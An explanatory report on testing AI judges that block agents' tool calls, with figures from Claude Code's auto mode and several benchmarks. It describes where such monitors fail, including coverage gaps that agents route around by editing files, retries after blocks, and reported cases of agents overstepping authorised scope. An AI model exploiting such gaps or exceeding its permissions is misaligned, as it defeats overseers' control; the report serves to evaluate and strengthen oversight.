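In August, Anthropic improved the biology classifier by rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. The work took several weeks and included asking experts for comments, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the changes cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Beno similarly found that adding counterexamples to a prompted judge's rule reduced false alarms. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful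 content, but does not report a miss rate.

By September, the safeguards on the next version raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model, partly because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin to account for the new model's greater hacking ability.

### From weapons questions to customer data

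Several parts of the method should work for the support agent, and the permitted list is probably the most useful. A company that trains its own judge should generate permitted emails as carefully as forbidden ones, including emails that are bad for some other reason, such as an unauthorised refund that exposes nobody's data. Otherwise the judge may learn to block anything that looks like misconduct. Setting the limit on false blocks first is also sensible. A limit of 0.1% would allow about ten false blocks among the agent's 9,900 permitted calls a month, and a manager can decide whether that is acceptable.

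The exchange classifier supports showing a judge the request along with the call. An email that says "the blue folder is ready" is ambiguous until the judge sees that someone asked the agent to use "blue folder" as a name for the customer list. A cascade should also work well for judging actions, and its first stage could be ordinary code. If only 1,500 of the agent's 10,000 calls send or share anything, code can pass those to the model and let the others run. Claude Code's judge also works in two stages.

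Judging an action such as sending an email is easier in one respect than judging a chatbot's reply, because the judge can read the whole email before it is sent. A chatbot's reply reaches the user word by word, so the 2025 output classifier had to judge unfinished text. Anthropic accepted a less accurate design to make this possible, and in about 1% of jailbreak attempts the classifier stopped the reply only after harmful information had reached the user. A judge of emails can use the more accurate design.

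The biggest difference is what makes something a violation. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text. Whether sending a list of home addresses is a breach depends on the recipient, and the judge can't learn who that is from training on text. It needs facts about the recipient that code has looked up, and its training examples would have to include the same email sent to different recipients.

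Anthropic has faced this problem in cybersecurity. A request to break into a network may read the same whether it comes from someone hired to test the network's defences or from a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its classifiers on Fable 5 block such requests for everyone rather than try to work that out, and Anthropic gives approved organisations access to a version with fewer restrictions. The support company can't block every email that contains customer data, so its judge has to assess authority case by case or rely on code that does.

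Probes transfer less well, partly because they require access to the activations of the agent's own model, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have. They may also have little to detect. In Wu and Gong's example of the onboarding folder, the agent doesn't know that one of the files contains pay guidance, so its activations probably contain no sign of a breach. The general lesson about pairs of judges still holds, and it suggests that a company would benefit more from adding a different kind of evidence, such as a scan of the attachment or a list of everyone who would gain access, than from having another language model read the same email.

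Switching to a weaker model doesn't help either. It works for dangerous knowledge because the weaker model can provide less of it, but if a weaker agent sends the same spreadsheet, it exposes the same customers.

Anthropic can justify spending weeks retraining a classifier when a rule changes, because one rule covers a very large number of users. The support company's rule applies only to that company and may change whenever it hires a new courier. Its best option is probably to keep the list of recipients in a prompt or a database, where an employee can edit it in minutes. If it trains a model at all, the model should handle the part of the job that stays the same, recognising when text reveals something about an identifiable customer.

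## Building a labelled test and reading its results

Whether a company prompts or trains a judge, it can learn the judge's error rates only by running the judge on calls for which people already know the right answer. These calls must resemble the agent's real work, and their labels must come from a source more reliable than the judge.

### Collecting the cases

Real violations are the best starting point because nobody had to imagine them. The support company could look for them in incident reports, customer complaints and old emails. Violations it knows about only because the judge blocked them don't help measure the miss rate, since the judge caught all of them.

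To find violations the judge missed, people have to read calls that it allowed. In the invented month from the first section, only 10 of the 9,811 allowed calls were violations, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain one or none. Reading extra calls of the risky kinds and weighting the results is more efficient. If the judge allowed 400 outside emails with attachments, and reviewers find four violations in a random 200 of them, the estimate for all 400 is about eight. Reviewers should also read some ordinary-looking calls, or their estimate will leave out violations that look harmless.

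There will still be too few real violations, so the company has to generate more. A good method is to take a permitted call and change one fact so that it breaks the rule, which means the correct label is known before anyone runs the judge. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested automatic checks of agents' work this way, by damaging finished work in known ways and counting how often a check still accepted it.

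Changing one fact also produces near misses, which are harmless calls that resemble violations, like the safe twins in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Under the support agent's written rule, some pairs might be:

| Breaks the rule | Near miss that the rule permits | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Email an invoice to an address that someone typed into the chat | Email it to the address on the customer's account | The recipient |
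| Share an address export with a colleague in marketing | Share it with a colleague in accounts | The recipient's job |
| Tell a supplier about a complaint from the only customer in Leeds | Tell the supplier that forty customers in Leeds complained | Whether anyone is identifiable |
| Send a stranger a sample email with a real customer's name | Send the same email with an invented name | Whether the data is real |

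Near misses, which resemble leaks but don't break the rule, show whether a judge blocks anything that looks like a leak. A strict score gives credit for a pair of cases only if both verdicts are right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image filters this way.

If the judge remembers earlier calls, the test also needs sequences of calls. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, had small models work through queues of requests, such as deleting files, some of which were under a legal hold. When the queue included an earlier item whose restriction someone had lifted, Qwen3.5-9B then acted on a similar item that was still restricted in 45 of 192 runs. When the earlier item was an ordinary one, it did so in 1 of 192. Every decision before the violation could be correct, so a test of single calls would not reveal the problem. A judge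 that starts afresh on each call should avoid it.

Finally, the company should set some scenarios aside and not look at them while it writes the rule or adjusts the judge. It should set aside every version of a scenario, because one version of the Leeds complaint is no longer a fair test if another helped to shape the rule. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, split their data this way, so that no recording of an agent's work was used in both training and testing. They also set aside entire websites. Their judge was 93.3% accurate on the kinds of site it had trained on and 90.8% accurate on the others.

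### Labelling blind

At least two people should label each case independently, using a written rulebook and without seeing the judge's verdict. A labeller who knows that the judge allowed an email may look less carefully for problems. The rulebook starts with the rule, followed by decisions about awkward cases, such as an email that bounced. When labellers disagree, they should keep a record of their original labels and write down why they chose the final label.

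Some cases have no answer because the evidence is missing. An old log may show that the agent shared a file that no longer exists. *ActPlane* (2026), which tests a system for controlling agents, lets its evaluator answer "unclear" when the evidence is insufficient or the original label is invalid. Without this option, labellers have to guess, and the test then marks the judge wrong for guessing differently.

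It helps to ask labellers both whether the call broke the rule given all the facts and whether anyone could have known that from what the judge saw. In Wu and Gong's example of the onboarding folder, the first answer is yes and the second is no. The company should still count such a case as a miss because the data leaked, but the remedy is to give the judge better inputs.

The company must also avoid discarding cases as ambiguous because the judge got them wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that taking this habit to the extreme, by counting every defect a check misses as harmless, reduces the measured error rate to zero.

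### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

Besides building the answer into a case, there are three common sources of labels: code that checks the result, people, and other models.

Code is cheap to run and consistent, but it checks only what someone specified. In τ²-bench, the customer-service test on which Sankar and colleagues tried LeanGuard, a program compares the final database with an answer key. An agent can end with the right database even if it broke the policy, for instance by skipping a required confirmation. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) found this kind of check too coarse for studying policy violations in a later version of the benchmark and in a similar one, so they relabelled 388 runs. A database check is even less adequate for the support agent, because reading a record and emailing it to a stranger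 doesn't change the customer database. The code would have to inspect the outbox.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared the sources directly. Im ran two OpenAI models as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task three times under each of four sets of safeguards, which produced 2,160 conversations. Four methods then scored every conversation:

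- the benchmark's own code, which uses the full answer key
- a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy added to its prompt
- a minimal check in code, which compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether a change happened

When the judge without the policy read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's code on only 56.2% of conversations. Most disagreements were conversations that the code failed and the judge passed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the code failed.

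To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of the scores. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that it should have refused to make, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow the customer to cancel. Im then gave the full text of these 120 conversations to the original judge and to stronger ones:

| Method | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled changes to the data correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
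|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| Minimal check | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own code | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |

Adding the policy made almost no difference to the weaker model and made the stronger one mark most of the correct conversations as failures. The minimal check did well partly because it used a fact from the answer key, which a judge in real use doesn't have. It also missed most of the required changes that the agent got wrong. The models graded whole conversations afterwards, so these figures don't measure how well they would block single calls. The results still show that a model's verdict, even a consistent one, is a poor substitute for a label.

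A company also can't correct for this by assuming that models are lenient. In *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing agents' compliance with policies, a model judge flagged 77% of 207 cases as violations, while people flagged 20%. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. If the company used that judge to label its test, most of the "violations" would be harmless calls, and a good judge that correctly passed them would appear to miss most violations.

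People's labels can be unreliable too. When Im and the colleague first labelled whether each conversation complied with the policy, they agreed on only 65%. They met to clarify the criterion and then relabelled separately, which raised agreement to 74.2%. Cohen's kappa was still only 0.306, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A rule that calls every conversation compliant matched 68.8% of their final labels on this question, and no automatic method did better.

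Their revised criterion considered only the final state, so an agent could break the policy, correct itself, and still pass. That criterion would be wrong for the support agent, because it can't take back an email. The company should label each call separately.

The two people who labelled *PROBE*'s 208 cases disagreed on only one. Clearer policies may explain this, but both labellers were also authors of the paper and may have shared assumptions that the policies don't state. The support company should therefore include a labeller who didn't help write the rule.

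Labellers can also make mistakes when the evidence they see is incomplete. Im found that the program preparing material for the labellers was cutting off some of the evidence, and fixed it before they started. The same kind of fault had already caused one of Im's safeguards to reject valid requests, because the text stopped before the order's status.

### What the public benchmarks measure

A benchmark about following policies may test an agent or a judge. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that τ²-bench tasks require the agent either to make a change correctly or to refuse, and the score depends on what the agent did. A test of a judge starts with actions that have already happened, or that someone has written, and compares the judge's verdicts with the labels. A high agent score doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. For example, if the agent never tries to leak data, the run doesn't test whether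 the judge would catch a leak.

Three benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench (Wen and colleagues), DynaBench and PolyGuard, mainly test judges. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench along with a judge called DynaGuard. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolyGuard, which is built from published policies. A fourth benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, from *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), mainly tests agents. Some of the scores below use F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are violations.

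| Benchmark | What it tests | Rules | Source of labels | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | Judging recorded steps of web agents | Rules that GPT-4o drafted from the recordings | A model imitating human labellers, with people reviewing doubtful cases | 90.5% accuracy (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| DynaBench | Judging chatbot conversations | Business policies, typically with 10 rules | People planned each violation or safe case, and models helped to write it | 83.6% accuracy (an earlier Jev) |
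| PolyGuard | Judging statements, requests and conversations | More than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies | A model wrote violations of a given rule, then safe versions | F1 from 64% for code to 90% for finance |
| GuardianAgentBench | Agents' answers and tool calls | An expected series of tool calls for each task | A model wrote the answer key, and at least two people approved it | 74.8% of tasks correct (Claude Opus 4.5) |

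The best judges on PolicyGuardBench may be close to the limit of what its labels can measure. When people relabelled 287 of its cases, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, about the same as the top judge's accuracy of 90.5%. The difference between that and the 90.1% scored by Wen and colleagues' own small judge therefore means little. Hoover and colleagues checked DynaBench's test labels and found 96% agreement, but they checked only 25 cases.

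None of the four closely matches the support agent's problem. Many of PolicyGuardBench's rules are action-level, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. DynaBench and PolyGuard test judges on text, so they don't show whether a judge can tell who will receive a file. GuardianAgentBench includes a small test of guardrails, which repaired 30 of one agent's 151 failures and turned 2 of its 429 successes into failures. But those guardrails check for missing arguments and unnecessary or forgotten tool calls, which are more about competence than forbidden outcomes.

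Success on one benchmark doesn't always carry over to another. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wen and colleagues' judge does well on PolicyGuardBench but fails on ATBench, a set of longer agent recordings in a different format. A company can use public scores to decide which judges to try, but it still needs its own test.

### How many cases are enough

Even with perfect labels, a test gives only an estimate of the error rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If the judge missed a share p of n violations, the 95% interval is:

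```
[ p + z²/2n  ±  z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ),   with z = 1.96
```

In the invented month, the judge missed 10 of 100 violations, so the interval for its miss rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. It wrongly blocked 99 of 9,900 permitted calls. The interval for that false-block rate is much narrower, at 0.8% to 1.2%, because there were many more permitted calls than violations.

When the judge misses nothing, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is:

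```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

The upper limit from the Wilson interval is slightly higher, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side where the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one:

| Independent violations, none missed | Upper limit by the rule of three | Upper limit by the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
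| 30 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |

Showing that a judge misses fewer than 0.1% of violations therefore requires testing it on about 3,000 violations, with none missed. A single miss raises the number required to about 4,700. The support agent produces 100 real violations a month, so collecting 3,000 would take two and a half years, and people would have to read every call to find them all.

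All these figures hold only if the cases are independent. Running one scenario 30 times doesn't make 30 independent cases, because a judge that misreads the Leeds email once will probably misread it again. If the company runs 100 scenarios 30 times each and sees no misses, it has 3,000 verdicts but perhaps only 100 independent cases. The upper limit is then 3%, not 0.1%. Rewording a scenario adds a little more information than repeating it, but usually much less than adding a new one.

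Im's results show how much repeated tasks can widen an interval. Each of the 90 tasks appeared in 24 conversations, so Im calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of whole tasks. The interval for the 56.2% agreement was 49.6% to 62.7%. Treating all 2,160 conversations as independent would have given about 54% to 58%. The conversations carried about as much information as 220 independent ones.

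Clustering can even change whether a difference is statistically significant. In one comparison by Tian and colleagues, the model Gemma-4-E4B broke the rule in 58 of 1,536 runs after a permitted look-alike, and in none of 1,536 runs without one. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But a test that grouped related runs gave a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, presumably because a few cases produced most of the violations.

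A confidence interval doesn't account for a test being easier than real use. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a model to stop coding agents from leaking data, a task close to the support agent's. The judge got all 217 cases right in a set that whoever wrote its rules had never seen. On a larger set of 927, it missed 13 violations and raised 17 false alarms. At that error rate, the chance of getting all 217 cases right would be less than one in a thousand, so the smaller set was almost certainly easier.

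Bhardwaj and colleagues found a bigger gap. They repaired their checks until none accepted any of 209 damaged pieces of work, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.8% on the acceptance rate. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of it. Those checks were ordinary code, but a company that keeps rewording its judge's rule to fix failures on one test could have the same problem, so it needs new cases after each round of changes.

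### Signs of a misleading score

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases are violations. Benchmarks often contain about as many violations as permitted cases, but only 1% of the support agent's calls are violations. A judge that misses 10% of violations and blocks 10% of permitted calls is 90% accurate on any mix. On the support agent's traffic, it would block 990 harmless calls a month along with 90 violations, while a judge that allowed every call would be 99% accurate.

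A useless judge can also get a misleadingly high F1. On PolicyGuardBench, where 42% of cases are violations, a judge that flags everything has an F1 of about 60%. The original Llama Guard scored 59.6% there, with an accuracy of only 42.6%, so it must have flagged nearly every case.

Many papers leave out the false-block rate, although readers can sometimes work it out. For two judges on DynaBench, Feng and colleagues give the accuracy, recall and F1, which together fit a test with 267 violations and 276 permitted cases:

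| | DynaGuard-8B | AdaGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 76.8% |
| Miss rate | 31.1% (83 of 267) | 25.1% (67 of 267) |
| False-block rate | 9.1% (25 of 276) | 21.4% (59 of 276) |

DynaGuard has the higher accuracy but misses more violations. Either judge would be hard to use for enforcement, which isn't obvious from accuracy alone.

Readers should also check whether a false-alarm rate is measured per call or per recording of an agent's work. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), for example, measures it per recording, and the recordings in one of its tests contain about 15 calls on average. If a judge's false-block rate were 1% per call and its errors were random, it would wrongly flag about 14% of harmless recordings of that length.

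Overall accuracy can hide poor results on the cases that matter most to a company with its own rule. *SingGuard*'s best version was 74% accurate overall when researchers changed the rules it had to apply. It was 92% accurate on content that was safe both by default and under the new rule, but only 57% accurate when the new rule forbade something the default allowed. A ban on sending order histories to a supplier is that kind of rule, because order histories don't look dangerous.

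A judge's confidence scores need their own test, especially if the company plans to send uncertain cases to a person. Pham and colleagues compared the confidence of several public guard models with how often they were right. On at least one unfamiliar format, the average gap between the two was more than 30 percentage points for every model, so a judge that reports 95% confidence can be right much less than 95% of the time.

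The last warning sign is a judge from the same model family as the labeller. A model may repeat its own mistakes when it marks another copy's answers, which makes the judge look better than it is. In GuardianAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, scored the agents and ran the guardrails. People agreed with its scoring in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which is reassuring overall, but the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 97%. The scoring could therefore be wrong far more often than the 0.5% of successes that the guardrails reportedly spoiled. A labeller from another family reduces the problem, but two different models can still share a misreading. Beno's two labelling models came from different companies and almost always agreed, but only people who know what the company that wrote the rule meant by it can confirm that the labels were right.

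## How often deployed judges of agent actions are wrong

Few companies have published error rates for a judge that blocks agents' actions in everyday use. Anthropic has published the most, for the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, and several outside groups have tested the same judge. It protects programmers' files and servers, but one of its main rules forbids sending private data to outsiders, so its error rates are relevant to the support agent.

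### Which calls reach the judge in Claude Code

Many of the agent's calls never reach the judge. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a fixed order of checks:

1. Ordinary code compares the call with the user's own permission rules, which can allow it, deny it or force a prompt.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones such as its own settings.
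3. The judge decides nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to allow any program to run, such as one that approves every Python command. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive command through if whoever wrote it didn't foresee a particular argument. Users can choose to send almost every shell command to the judge, though this adds some delay.

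The judge works in two stages, with the same model and nearly the same prompt. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err towards blocking. If its answer is to block, the model reasons through the case in the second stage and makes the final decision.

At launch, the judge had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or disrupting other people's work. A few exceptions allowed harmless actions that matched a rule, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic has since added many rules and relaxed others. One added rule, which is close to the support agent's rule, blocks sensitive details in anything the agent sends to other people, unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient.

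By August, Anthropic had also introduced "hard denies", which neither an exception nor the user's request can lift. The only built-in one covers leaking data. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the judge no longer has to decide whether the user consented to a leak. It still has to recognise one.

After a block, the agent looks for another route, and repeated blocks bring back manual prompts. Since March, the agent in most sessions no longer receives the judge's reason, only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the call. Too many blocks also no longer end a run with nobody to ask. The agent now carries on without the blocked action, which gives it more chances to find a version the judge will miss. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the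 time, although real retries are unlikely to be independent.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most other Claude apps on those plans. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in general. Anthropic's published tests cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the judge works in the other apps.

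### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on two sets of dangerous actions: 52 real cases in which Claude overreached and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The real cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

| | False blocks on real calls | Misses on real overreaching actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
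|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reversed about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but it also reversed about 11% of the correct blocks on real overreaching actions. At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 840 of the 9,900 permitted calls in the support agent's hypothetical month and miss seven of the 100 violations. Adding the second stage would reduce the blocked permitted calls to about 40 but increase the missed violations to 17. That may be a good trade for a coding agent whose user can undo most mistakes, but it is harder to accept when each miss exposes a customer.

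The 17% is very uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval doesn't reflect bias in how Anthropic found the cases. An overreach entered the test only if someone noticed it, and the ones nobody noticed may also be harder for a judge to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 actions, so that stage's 6.6% is probably optimistic.

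For the 0.4% figure, Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the blocked calls were harmless, or whether the 10,000 calls included those that skip the judge. If only 3,000 of them reached the judge, for example, the 40 false blocks would be 1.3% of the calls it checked. The rate per call checked is the better guide for a company whose judge will check every outgoing email.

### Why the judge misreads consent

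In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge read too much into the user's consent, such as by treating a vague request as permission. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge didn't check whether that approval covered the full effect of the new one. This may be why the judge did better on the synthetic leaks, since a user's request is less likely to resemble permission to send passwords to a stranger.

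Judges don't always make this mistake. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an operation fixed and changed only the evidence that someone had authorised it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after a manager revokes it. Each of the 40 test scenarios had two permitted and two forbidden versions, making 160 cases. Two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, got every case right. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones.

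These cases were easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because each came with a policy and a record of who had granted what, whereas a request like "Clean up the PR" comes with neither. Safeguard did much worse on a second test, based on formal access rules, where it refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. In one, it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted. A support company can help the judge by recording the recipient, data and expiry date of each approval, though the judge may still make mistakes when one permission depends on another.

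Some actions are blocked because the judge fails to return a usable decision. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to set out its findings in a structured format, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked all of these, so the judge would have scored well on a count of prevented violations even though it usually failed to decide. Claude Code also blocks a call when its judge returns no usable verdict. Blocking is the safe choice, but a company should count these failures separately, because a better rule won't fix them.

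### The stress test with ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published an independent test of auto mode in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old branches of code. In each, the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves open which targets to act on, how far the action may reach or how risky it may be. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled them, with people checking its labels. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

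| | Violations | Missed | Permitted actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the judge | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Skipped the judge | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

The first row may be the most worrying because the judge blocked 30% of the violations it read and 32% of the permitted actions. Its verdicts were almost no help in telling the two apart. Making the judge stricter would probably have blocked more of both. It seems to have reacted to how dangerous an action looked, since it blocked more permitted actions in the riskier settings.

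The second row shows a gap in coverage. The judge never read 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to files in the project folder. Exempting such edits makes sense for source code, but some project files, such as a list of running services, also control other things. When the usual command for removing old build files was unavailable, agents often edited the file that tracked those build files instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the violations in that group of tasks.

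The effect of such a gap is easy to calculate:

```
overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m
```

In AmPermBench, 36% of violations skipped the judge, and the judge missed 70% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 81%. Even with a perfect judge, the overall miss rate would have been 36%.

The support agent could have the same gap. Suppose the judge checks every email and file share but not the agent's edits to the company's help pages. If the agent pastes a customer's complaint into a public article, the judge will miss the leak. The company therefore needs a list of every tool whose output an outsider could eventually read, including tools that seem to change only internal files.

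The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because the two tests used different mixes of cases. AmPermBench contains only requests with unclear limits, where the judge tends to misread consent. Anthropic's 52 actions were overreaches that somebody had noticed, and many were probably clearer. For example, a judge that missed 10% of clear overreaches and 70% of ambiguous ones would miss 17% overall if about one in eight were ambiguous. The definition of a violation also differed. Ji and colleagues judged actions against the authorised scope, while many of Anthropic's cases came from an employee refusing the action.

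Neither figure is the miss rate for all of Claude Code's traffic, and both are several months old. The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but by September it had moved to Sonnet 5 and had a longer list of rules.

### Auto mode outside coding

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on work closer to the support agent's. For each of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, they generated calls the task didn't need. If the task was to update a rent payment, an unneeded call might change the amount to one cent or redirect a different payment. They had the agent propose each call and recorded whether auto mode allowed it. In the score, a harmless read had a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment to someone else had a weight of 27.

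Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls on this weighted measure, with a 95% interval of 26% to 34%. Four research systems that used the same underlying model allowed 8% to 11%. A list of the tools each task needed, with no check on recipients or amounts, would have allowed 36%.

Auto mode's rules don't forbid every action a task doesn't need, so the 30% isn't a miss rate. For example, checking a bank balance unnecessarily breaks no rule. But a rule like "support staff may see only the records they need for a ticket" does depend on need, and these results suggest that a general-purpose judge won't enforce it closely without more specific instructions.

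In return, auto mode rarely refused permitted calls. In one comparison, it refused four to eight of 316 such calls, or 1.3% to 2.5%, while the four research systems refused between 5% and 32% of the same calls. The difference between auto mode and these systems therefore seems to be partly a choice about how much inconvenience to accept.

Sharma and colleagues also repeated the whole test with identical inputs. The overall score barely changed, but 4% to 5% of the individual verdicts differed between any two runs. If a support company tests a borderline email once and the judge blocks it, the company can't assume the judge will block it again.

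When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to make each call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This isn't necessarily a fault in a tool that serves one programmer, since auto mode is supposed to respect what the user asks for. But it would be a serious weakness in the support agent, because a salesperson could get the customer list by asking for it. The support company needs rules that an ordinary employee's request can't override, like Anthropic's hard denies.

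### How the judge compares with people

A judge that misses 17% of overreaches could still be an improvement if the people it replaces miss more. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

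| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. The table suggests that adding an inattentive person to the judge would catch few of the commands the judge misses, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed.

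The gap is far too large to be chance, but the study's conditions favoured the judge. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test the ambiguous consent that causes most of auto mode's known misses. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used or how often each side blocked harmless ones. If there were only a few commands, the 89% is much less certain than you would expect from 1,053 trials.

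Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

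This is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If a session was flagged because the agent attempted something dangerous and auto mode blocked it, that session would add to auto mode's total of flagged sessions without adding any harm. A model graded the sessions, so its mistakes about consent could also affect the result.

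Anthropic designed and reported both comparisons, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Some outside evidence also shows people missing many threats, though a smaller share than in Anthropic's comparisons. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords.

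Players did worst when a familiar command ran a harmful script. They approved three such commands 52.5% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of the requests to clear an ordinary build folder. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

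Expectations probably explain much of the difference between missing a third of threats and missing 86%. About 34% of the commands in Wauters's game were threats, and the players knew they were looking for them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday work. The game's players also chose to take part, and the two groups saw different commands, so neither figure is a general human miss rate.

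Expertise and concern may not help much either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. These answers were self-reported, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

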